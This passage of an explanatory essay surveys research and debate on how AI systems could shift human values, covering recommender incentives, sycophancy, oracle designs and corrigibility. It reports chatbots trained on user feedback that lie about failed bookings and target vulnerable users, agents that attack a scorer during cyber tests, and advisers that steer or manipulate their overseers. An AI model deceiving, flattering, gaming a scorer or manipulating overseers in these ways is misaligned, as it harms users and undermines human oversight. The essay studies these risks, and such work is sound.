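These cases are very weak evidence that AIs will act directly, because the settings were cyber tests. Such tests give an AI access to computers and reward it for technical success, so we should expect mostly technical acts even from an AI that would try to influence people in other settings. METR also judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is very different from trying to control humanity's future. And a single refusal is almost no evidence of how often such pressure would succeed.

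### Influence as preparation

Nesov partly accepts the order of events in the cocoon scenario, with influence first and direct action later. He thinks persuasion alone could lead to takeover given enough time, but he doesn't expect there to be enough. He therefore thinks an AI would need a faster second step, and persuasion could help by getting the AI's own developer to go along with it. In the example above, where influence was worth 20, an AI with a 15% chance of success would not attempt takeover, but it would if a short persuasion campaign inside the company raised that chance to 30%.

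Technical actions can also make it easier to influence people later. Redwood Research warns that AIs coordinating without permission could compromise security systems, gain a lasting foothold inside an AI company, or develop ideas that spread into future models. If those models talked to the public, the ideas could reach people.

Preparing for direct action may require much less influence over people than changing their culture. The reader who imagined the contagious ideology also describes AIs that win over a few politicians and get permission to build self-replicating factories on the ocean floor. The factories multiply until their waste heat boils the oceans. The politicians only have to vote for the plan once, and their values don't have to change.

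## The view that training and markets produce such influence without a plan

An AI can also change what people value without a plan, or any aim beyond the score it earns in training. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point in 2019 about recommender systems on social media. Such a system can learn through reinforcement learning, which trains it to earn a reward, often clicks. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes Russell as saying that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to get more reward, and that "the state of the world in this case is your brain". On his account, the system makes people more predictable so that it can send them things it can predict they will click on.

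The system can get more clicks by becoming better at guessing what a user already likes, or by changing the user's tastes so that they are easier to guess. The company presumably wanted only the first.

### When a change of opinion pays

Carey and colleagues test for such an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, a map of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. The map shows the decision the system makes, the relevant facts about the world, and the quantity that training tries to raise. For a system that picks posts, part of it looks like this:

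posts → user's opinions → clicks

The system can have what the paper calls a control incentive over the user's opinions only if the arrows lead from its decision, through those opinions, to its reward, as they do here. The paper's other example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects the results, but the lecturer has no control incentive over it because the decision doesn't affect who falls ill.

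An earlier definition counted anything a system would change if it magically could. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once. Carey and colleagues wanted to count only what the system can actually affect. Let X be the fact in question, d an alternative decision and U the total reward. The system has a control incentive over X if, in some situation that can arise,

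E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

E is the average when the system acts optimally, and if several ways of acting are equally good, the condition has to hold for all of them. In the example of the posts, suppose the user saw the same posts but had the opinions that other posts would have produced. If that would change the expected number of clicks, the system has an incentive to control opinions.

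The diagram alone can rule out such an incentive but can't show that one exists. Its arrows would be the same even if users clicked just as often after their views changed, in which case the system would gain nothing by changing their opinions.

### Looking one step ahead or two

Suppose a system shows a user two items in turn and chooses between balanced content and content that shifts the user's tastes. The click probabilities below are invented.

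| Content | First item | Second item | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Taste-shifting | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Taste-shifting, scored by the user's original tastes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A system that looks one step ahead picks the balanced content, which scores 0.5 against 0.4 for the taste-shifting content. A system that looks two steps ahead picks the taste-shifting content, which scores 1.3 against 1.0 because the changed user is much easier to please. Neither system favours one set of tastes over another.

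Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts, instead of for real clicks. The original user would have only a 0.4 chance of clicking on the second taste-shifting item, so the taste-shifting content scores 0.8 and the balanced content again scores higher, at 1.0. The diagram no longer has an arrow from the changed opinions to the reward.

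Posts can still affect opinions in the redesigned system, so it may change people by accident. An image generator that puts faint red stripes in its pictures for no reason would pass this test. Allowing accidental changes in opinion may be an advantage, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a good argument. A system with an incentive to keep everyone's opinions fixed would have to avoid giving good arguments.

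The remedy works only if the system's own influence hasn't affected the model of the user. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats each post as independent of the others, or one that learns from users who have each seen only one post. Both are hard to arrange for a service that people have used every day for years. Suppose the company instead fits the model to last year's clicks, and some of last year's users had already acquired the new taste. Suppose also that these users click on taste-shifting content with a chance of 0.9, that everyone else does so with a chance of 0.4, and that the predicted chance for balanced content is 0.5. Once users with the new taste make up more than a fifth of the data, the predicted chance for taste-shifting content rises above 0.5, and the system goes back to shifting tastes.

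The paper also warns about proxies. The company might remove opinions from the objective but reward the system for keeping users excited. If the excited users happen to be the ones whose opinions have changed, the system may choose the same posts as before.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that scoring an AI system by a person's original wishes can even reward it for changing them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences. Whether the system should serve his earlier or later self is partly a moral question. The paper compares eight objectives. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that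 doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

A simpler remedy would be to stop the system from looking more than one step ahead. This works in the table, but it fails for clickbait, which attracts a click now and loses the user's trust later. If clickbait earns 0.7 and then 0.2, a system that looks one step ahead chooses it over balanced content, while one that looks two steps ahead does not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They also prove, for a simplified case in which the user can change once and never change back, that causing the change always earns more over a long enough horizon if the changed user brings more reward on average than the unchanged one could. In one of their examples, a man dislikes conspiracy theories until the system has shown him some. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one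 and earns 100 each time after that, so converting him produces a net gain if the system looks at least three steps ahead.

### Incentives that a new training method can reveal

A developer might build a system that looks only one step ahead, then later make it look further ahead without meaning to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this could happen. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the system's score, and revealed if the system would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough training and capacity. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. In the table, the incentive to shift tastes is present for both systems but hidden for the one that looks only one step ahead.

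They tested this with a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. By cooperating, the learner loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Training that counts only the present round should teach it never to cooperate, and ordinary training almost always did. The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the game and the reward had not changed. A learner that tended to cooperate had often done so in the previous round too, so its score often included the extra point when the second layer compared learners.

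Even without a second layer, a standard method called Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative rounds tended to follow one another, which made cooperation look better than it was.

The team also built a toy news recommender. Each article at the top of the page made users more interested in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without the second layer, using 20 recommenders in each population. The second layer produced accurate recommenders sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. This extra drift appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Less accurate recommenders caused less drift with the second layer than without it.

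As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner between copies of its environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests, except in some small populations where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well for the recommender.

Krueger and colleagues programmed the drift into their simulated users, so the experiment doesn't show how easily real people change. It does show that a developer can keep the same reward and get very different behaviour by changing how it selects among models. Ordinary business practice can work like the second layer. Suppose a company trains several versions of a chatbot to write replies that people like immediately, tries them on real users for a week, and keeps the most-used version. The company has then selected for effects that last a week, even though it trained each version on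 single replies.

### Simulated approval

A thumbs-up button can give a chatbot a similar incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the process repeated. The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

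In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users disliked hearing about the failure, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to make them doubt that the trip was a good idea. In a therapy setting, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, so it learned to do so. In a political setting, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions. In the last setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

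The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of simulated users, rather than all of them, rewarded bad behaviour. The chatbot learned to identify these users from hints about their character. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else suitable advice, even when the hints didn't say that these users were gullible. The incentive can therefore arise even when few users are vulnerable, and a chatbot that behaves well on average can still harm the people most open to influence.

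The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. They first mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, but the chatbot stayed harmful in the therapy setting. They also used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying to trying to talk the user out of the trip, which the second AI was less likely to catch.

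The researchers also asked some of the trained models to write out their reasoning. The models nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user, and were often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. Such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so it may not be evidence of a plan. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

The experiment supports Russell's argument in part, by showing that training on approval can produce flattery and deception that no one asked for. It isn't good evidence that training will produce slow changes in what people want, partly because no real people took part. Most of the chatbots earned approval immediately, by pleasing users as they already were. The chatbot benefited from first changing what someone did only in the setting with the unsure users, and the researchers call that setup unrealistic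 because the harmful choice always led to a good experience. They also tried training over ten steps instead of one or two and found no significant increase in harm, perhaps because the longer training was unstable.

### Real approval

Companies have since trained models on the approval of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how often people will react to a chatbot's reply with "Love". Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. "Love" reactions also correlated with long-term use of the product, which makes them attractive to a business. But the paper warns that the prediction mostly captures positive tone, and recommends combining it with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

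The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

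The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

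This is the view's clearest example from a real product. OpenAI hadn't set out to make the model flatter people, but both the model's training and its trial on real users favoured flattery. We can't tell how much the thumbs-up button contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The case also doesn't show that anyone's values changed, which would require measuring users as well as the model.

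Meta has tried more deliberately to make chatbots engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen groups of users for a week each, and seven raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, which are roughly how widely and how intensively people used the characters.

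These gains don't necessarily mean that the users changed. Over the same project, the share of instructions that the characters followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so people may have just liked a better product. Meta also made limited use of users' behaviour. Its main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging, because data from ordinary users was too noisy. The team tried to predict several kinds of user behaviour but used only two of the predictions, whether people would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It used these only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues say that using such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open problem.

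Annotators' judgments are cleaner, and Williams and colleagues point out another advantage. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't learn to exploit one person's weaknesses, though it can still learn what works on annotators in general.

Sycophancy may also begin before models are trained on approval. Researchers often blame that training, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a formal argument that it can amplify biases in people's judgments. But the evidence from models trained only to continue text is mixed. One study found sycophancy in them, while a later test of OpenAI's models of this kind did not. If sycophancy comes partly from human writing, ending training on approval would not eliminate it.

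### From one system to a culture

So far, someone has always chosen the reward and could change it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture, where there is no single reward to change. They treat ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread because they exploit people's weaknesses.

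Until now, every cultural variant has needed people to carry it. According to the paper, this limited how harmful a culture could become, because communities with very destructive customs tended to lose out to others, and the customs disappeared with them. Ideologies have still led people to murder and even genocide, but an ideology that killed all its followers could not last.

AI systems can now write stories and songs, recommend them, and talk to people about them. As they do more of this work, ideas will spread partly according to how easily AI systems can process and repeat them. The human needs that used to hold back harmful ideas would matter less. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would also have a reason, and more money, to promote ideas that make this acceptable.

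Each step toward such a culture could be attractive. Many people would like more affection and patience than others give them, and an AI can supply both without limit. Once friends and colleagues get their news and entertainment through AI systems, anyone who refuses to do the same is at a disadvantage. New ideas would also appear faster, but people would still need time to learn which ones are harmful, as they did with spam and online radicalization.

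The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users found it fascinating and posted their conversations, which then became training data for other companies' models. A few lines of text could later make a large Meta model behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and companies now usually alter their public models to prevent such behavior. The case shows that a pattern can spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, and that companies can suppress a pattern they find embarrassing.

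Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed this influence would find it harder, though not impossible, to stop because the usual defences depend on one another. Governments could protect culture from companies, for instance, but companies with growing wealth can influence both governments and public opinion. This argument is strongest once AI has taken over much of the economy.

The argument about culture also depends on how much people can spend. As long as people pay for chatbots, films and news, companies have to offer something people want, and ideas that suit only AI systems would not sell. Kulveit and colleagues expect wages to shrink as AI replaces human labour, which would leave people with less to spend. But they also describe a milder outcome in which people live well on investments or public payments. Human culture might then flourish but still lose influence, as they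 say has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art but remain marginal in the countries around them. That would be much less severe than ideas hostile to people spreading unchecked.

The baseline for this cultural drift is also hard to identify. Kulveit and colleagues concede that people's preferences come largely from their culture, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have made no sense to many earlier societies. A change in values therefore doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. They think one can still ask whether a culture is good for the people in it, but that is a different standard from whether it matches what people used to want.

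### Ability and direction

Even if a system would benefit from changing people, it may not be able to. Carroll and colleagues noted in their paper on manipulation that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, while one that can change them easily often will. In the two-step example, the system that looks ahead chooses taste-shifting content only if it raises the chance of a second click above 0.6. If the chance rises only to 0.55, the total is 0.95, which is less than the 1.0 from balanced content. A system that becomes more persuasive could therefore gain an incentive to change people even if its objective stays the same.

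Systems that can change people may also push them in different directions. Grace's AI always promotes red stripes, but a system trained for clicks would promote them only if people who love stripes click more, and next year it might promote something else. If 100 systems each push a value by one unit, the total is 100 units when they all push the same way, but typically only about 10 when each pushes in a random direction, because most of the pushes cancel out.

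The effects of flattery may also cancel out. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites research on 11 models which, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Such a model could make people on both sides of a dispute surer of their views. They might end up further apart or slower to change their minds, but society as a whole would not move toward any particular value.

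The systems would not be independent, though. Many developers use similar training data and similar signs of approval, so their systems are likely to share some biases. If the directions of the 100 pushes had a correlation of only 0.2, the typical total would rise from 10 units to about 46. The most likely shared direction is toward making people easier to please, because almost any system rewarded for approval would get more reward from such people, on any topic.

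## The view that an AI which only advises is safer

Some researchers would respond to these dangers by building a powerful AI only as an oracle, which gives advice but never acts. If its goal were to put red stripes everywhere, it could recommend them to a packaging firm, but the boxes would stay plain unless a manager agreed.

The manager can refuse the whole plan or any step of it. She can also catch an honest mistake, such as a wrong cost estimate, before the firm spends any money. If the plan goes badly, shareholders and courts know who approved it.

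Suppose an AI produces 1,000 plans a year and 20 of them are harmful. If it carries them out itself, all 20 do harm. If it only advises, and a reviewer recognizes nine out of ten harmful plans, only two get through. However, the firm has to use the reviewer's time and loses the good plans she refuses by mistake.

### Oracles and tools

Nick Bostrom studied oracles with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in 2012, and discussed them again in his 2014 book. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that discussions of oracles usually assumed an AI with dangerous aims of its own that people would have to confine. He preferred what he called a tool, which would not need confining because it would have no aims.

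Karnofsky's example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but has no goal of getting anyone to a destination. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for neglecting the option of building AI as a tool. On his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best by some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the calculation, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives.

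Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that this is much harder for open-ended questions. A driver knows what matters about a route, and a map can show nearly all of it. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, so the tool has to choose which ones to put in its summary. To choose well, it needs a good idea of what people care about, and giving an AI that understanding is a large part of what makes a safe agent hard to build. If the tool chooses badly, the user may approve a plan without learning of the one consequence she would have objected to.

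Tools may also not remain tools for long. Karnofsky accepted that people could turn one into an agent fairly easily, by connecting its recommendations to something that carries them out. They often have good reason to, because waiting for a person to approve each step takes time. An autopilot or trading program that asked permission before each action would be useless.

### A scientist without aims

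The most detailed recent proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe as a system for understanding the world rather than changing it. One part, the world model, comes up with theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other part takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is given X. In simplified form, the calculation is

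P(Y | X) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

For example, X might be "a firm prints red stripes on its boxes" and Y "its sales rise within a year". If one theory has probability 0.7 and implies a 20% chance of higher sales, and the only other theory implies 60%, the answer is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 32%. The system does not decide whether the firm prints the stripes.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, ways to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They think that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. They try to limit the last two by allowing the system only to report probabilities and by training it to have no preferences. Ordinary training to predict correctly doesn't create a preference in their sense, but counting one kind of error twice as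 heavily as another does. For example, a system penalized twice as much for underestimating the appeal of stripes as for overestimating it would be biased in favor of stripes.

The design also gives the system little freedom to choose its answers, because each consistent question has exactly one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions. A perfectly trained system therefore couldn't choose an answer to influence the reader. It would start fresh with each question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one conversation to the next.

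One of the system's theories might still contain a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the system halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and an elaborate plan would need many more. But a real system would only approximate the correct probabilities, and they say that hidden aims need more research.

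The Scientist AI could also check other AIs. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would break some plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if that chance was too high. This might help where human reviewers are slow or easy to persuade, but people would still have to write the rules and decide how much risk to accept.

If the design worked, the AI itself wouldn't plan to influence people, but people could still use it to influence each other. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could have it write propaganda tailored to particular voters, or build an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. They suggest having a second copy of the AI screen the questions and answers, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

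### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an AI that only predicts can change what happens, because people act on its predictions. Suppose retailers ask one how likely it is that red stripes will be next year's most popular pattern. If the forecast is below 50%, they order few striped goods, and the chance is 5%. If it is 50% or more, they fill their shops with stripes, and the chance is 98%. Two forecasts would then be accurate:

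| Forecast | Chance once retailers have read it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

The last column shows a common score for forecasts, where lower is better. For an accurate forecast p, the score equals p × (1 − p), which is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. An AI that chooses whichever forecast will score best therefore forecasts 98%, and the shops fill with red stripes. The AI has no preference for stripes and would have promoted beige if that had made the market easier to predict.

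An AI rewarded for its accuracy over many years could do this on purpose. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that an oracle might change the world so that questions about it are easier to answer, or manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions. Stuart Russell has a similar worry about recommender systems that make people more predictable.

One remedy, which Armstrong developed with Xavier O'Rorke in 2017, is to score only forecasts that nobody reads. Suppose the company seals one forecast in ten, chosen at random, and ignores the other nine when it scores the AI. Retailers who receive no forecast order few striped goods, so the chance is 5% in the sealed cases. The AI can't tell in advance which forecasts the company will seal, so it scores best by always forecasting 5%.

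This takes away the AI's reason to steer, but its forecasts can still have an effect. Suppose stripes have a 60% chance of winning if retailers receive no forecast. The AI says 60%, and retailers who read this fill their shops with stripes, which raises the chance to 98%. The forecast has changed the likely outcome, and it is wrong once people have read it. Sealing also works badly if many copies of the AI answer the same question. The company might seal one copy's forecast while retailers read the others, and the sealed copy would then do best by predicting how those other forecasts affect the retailers.

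Bengio and colleagues propose asking the AI for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it at once. This can fail if what the AI has learned leads it to give that assumption zero probability, because any answer would then be consistent with its training. They also propose having a second copy of the AI judge whether publishing the first copy's answer would do harm.

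### When the adviser changes the judge

The main objection to relying on a veto is that it protects people only while they judge by values that the adviser hasn't changed. In the example of the 1,000 plans, the reviewer refused 18 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose that after a year of talking to the AI, she shares its taste and refuses only five, so 15 harmful plans get through instead of two. The firm would see refusals of harmful plans fall from 18 to five in its records, but it could see the same fall if the AI were proposing fewer harmful plans.

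*Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* describes an AI that obeys every order and never hides a rebellious aim. ("Corrigible" means willing to accept correction, including being switched off.) The AI gets its way because it "just curates what it gets told", meaning that it influences which orders people give it. To an observer, a person seems to decide and the AI seems to obey. The author compares this to recommendation algorithms, which follow users' preferences while also shaping them, and expects an AI with a detailed model of a leader's mind to have far more influence.

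*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) similarly argues that a safeguard is pointless if the AI could lead the human to the same outcome without violating it. Paul Christiano, who was working on ways to train corrigible AIs, agreed in a comment that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely or found a training method likely to produce it.

In 2018, Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, divided the danger into two problems. In one, a well-meaning AI corrupts people's values by accident. Software that labels pictures often fails on pictures unlike the ones it learned from, and Dai suspects that human values have the same weakness. An AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could offer pleasures that some part of them can't resist. While searching for what people like best, it might also find things that fool their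 judgment.

Dai's example of an untested situation is a person who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Most people have no settled view on whether he may turn the game off, or whether it matters if he saves it first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy. An adviser who helped them form a view could have a large effect on their values without contradicting anything they already believed.

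One researcher replied that people, unlike an image classifier, can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, so that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he said both can be wrong in the same direction, and gave Nazism and cults as examples of people exploiting this. He thought the check would be much less reliable against an AI that searched hard for arguments to get past it.

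Dai's other problem is that if many people have AIs, some will use them to deliberately corrupt other people's values for their own benefit. Attack looks easier than defence because an attacker can check whether the target has started to behave as intended, and an AI can learn from that. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and there is no clear test for that. A person could cut off all outside contact, including with people who might be repeating what an AI told them, but then he would also stop learning.

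Simple aims make the contest more uneven. Suppose one person is certain that red stripes are the highest good, while another is unsure what matters and wants to keep thinking about it. The first can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind, but if the second did the same, he might miss an argument he needs. The second person's AI also has a harder job, because it has to help him change his mind for good reasons while protecting him from bad ones. Dai concludes that AIs with simple aims, or with owners who think their own values are simple, have a large advantage in manipulating others and resisting manipulation.

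A fanatic who blocks all criticism doesn't hear about his own mistakes. He also has to persuade people who know he wants something from them, which is harder than persuading people who trust him. The asymmetry is probably worst for people who rely on an adviser without knowing whose aims it serves.

In a discussion around the same time, Dai guessed that well-meaning AIs corrupting human values posed an existential risk comparable to that from badly motivated AIs, and put each risk above 20%, assuming superhuman AI. Christiano thought that work on corrupted values would do roughly a tenth as much good as work on AIs' motives. Neither based his estimate on measurements. Christiano doubted that a lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, because most people don't care much how their values change. He suggested that someone who does care could be kept away from the competition and allowed to develop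 at their own pace before taking control of their resources. Their values could then guide the AI even if everyone else's had changed.

### An AI that accepts correction and never receives any

In one thought experiment, a "superintelligent messiah" sincerely wants to help his followers, and they know it. They are so devoted that they gladly do whatever he suggests, including drinking cyanide. A corrigible messiah would stop if they told him to, but it doesn't occur to them to tell him.

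In the AI version, people with a superintelligent helper become cleverer, share much more knowledge, and end up in permanent bliss. They can stop at any time, but they never get around to asking whether they should do something about animal suffering, and by the end nobody wants to ask. The author doesn't expect such an AI to wipe out humanity and thinks it would greatly improve people's lives, but he thinks the outcome could still be a catastrophe because people might lose most of the good they could have done.

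One critic answered that being able to correct an AI matters more than the story suggests. If the messiah poisons a few followers, the others can find out and tell him to stop, whereas an incorrigible one would carry on. People would still need to be wise enough not to give terrible orders, but they would no longer depend on the AI being wise too. The critic also suggested limiting the AI's abilities, restricting it to a narrow field, or leaving it unsure where people's approval comes from. The author accepted much of this and said that limiting the AI's power now seemed more workable to him. He still found it hard to imagine an AI that was superhuman at engineering or strategy and understood people well enough to be corrigible, yet wasn't also superhumanly persuasive.

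Another critic asked why people who had become cleverer and had more time to think would choose worse than people do today. He also thought the same story would apply to any civilization that keeps inventing things. The author replied that good ideas usually spread from reasonable people to some of the powerful, and from them to everyone else. If an AI made one group far more powerful than the rest and that group didn't listen to reasonable people, the ideas might never spread. That makes the story more plausible for a few people with a very powerful AI than for billions of people with competing advisers.

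The argument seems strongest for small changes that nobody would think to correct. In the discussion of the post, Dai imagines asking an AI to help him survive. The AI works out that members of a church have friends who look after them, and converts him to a religion. If the AI's trainers regard this as ordinary religious education, they won't train it to avoid doing this. The AI has told no lies and is doing what he asked, and he is probably grateful afterwards.

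### What developers tell their assistants

AI companies have written rules about this sort of influence, although their assistants now often act as well as advise. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also asks Claude to offer balanced views where relevant, be wary of promoting its own, and encourage people to think for themselves. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

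OpenAI's Model Spec, which plays a similar role for its models, forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts hiding relevant facts and emphasizing some viewpoints over others as steering. This covers the AI that mentions only the designers who love red stripes, even though everything it says about them is true.

These rules deal best with planned manipulation. An image generator that accidentally puts faint stripes in its pictures has no agenda and nothing to hide. It is also hard for an assistant to avoid selecting which ideas people see. Someone who asks how to decorate a nursery wants a few ideas, so the assistant has to leave out thousands of others. If it picks the same few for millions of parents, it may change what nurseries look like, even though each answer was reasonable.

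The rules also don't settle the case of the church. It seems fine for an assistant to mention that churches offer company and practical help, list some secular clubs as well, and leave the choice to the user. But a year of such conversations might end in a conversion that no single answer would have produced. Under the constitution, some kinds of reliance on Claude are acceptable if the person would endorse them on reflection, but it is unclear whether that endorsement still counts once the AI has influenced the reflection.

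Writing rules for a model also doesn't ensure that it follows them. Training may reward answers that please users, as it did with an OpenAI update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic.

### When advice is safer than action

Advice is clearly safer when people can check it without relying on the adviser. A driver can tell whether a route was good after driving it. An engineer can test a part before fitting it, and a mathematician can run a proof through a program that checks each step. In these cases, the decision to accept or reject the advice doesn't depend much on the person's preferences, so an adviser would gain little by changing those preferences. It also helps if the person decides what would make a plan bad before asking the AI for one, or gets a second opinion from someone who doesn't use the same AI.

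Limiting an AI to advice protects people least when they ask it what to want. A firm that asks how to print stripes cheaply can check the answer against its bills. But if it asks what would make its boxes beautiful, it can judge the answer only by its own taste, which an adviser it consults every day may have shaped.

The volume of advice also matters. A person can read 1,000 plans in a year, but if she has to approve 1,000 in an hour, she has 3.6 seconds for each, and in practice the AI is making the decisions. Her signature then mainly shifts the blame to her. It also makes the AI's role harder to detect afterwards, because an investigator will find an unauthorized purchase more suspicious than one a manager signed.

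Restricting an AI to advice still removes some of the worst possibilities. An AI that can only display text can't break into a data centre by itself, and even if it wins over an official, it needs him to act, which his colleagues might notice. The benefit is large if direct action is the greater danger, but much smaller if the AI is very persuasive, if its users have no other source of advice, or if they have begun to approve its plans without reading them.

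## When is a change of values a wrong?

An adviser who changes someone's values hasn't necessarily wronged them. Parents, friends, books and advertisements also change people's values. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that values differ between generations, partly according to how secure people felt when they were young, and shift again as people age. Adolescents care more about novelty and peer approval, while older people care more about close relationships. Some institutions change values deliberately, and most people approve. Schools teach fairness and tolerance, and health campaigns try to make people stop wanting to smoke.

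### Descendants with other values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of this ordinary process. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, and that they have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He also assumes that technology and the economy will change more than 50 times faster within about a century. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values we would dislike, even if nobody builds an advanced AI.

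At 50 times the present rate, a thousand years of cultural change would take 20 years, so people would live to see it. Older people would then probably share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they disliked, as Hanson described in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon.

Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases two debates that Hanson held on this subject, one of them with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Hanson listed things about the present that would upset people from the distant past. For example, we no longer worship their gods, we talk back to authority, and we care more about romance than about devotion to family. Mowshowitz replied that an average ancient Greek would see a lot of good in our world once the shock wore off, and that most people from the past would, on reflection, accept changes such as the end of slavery.

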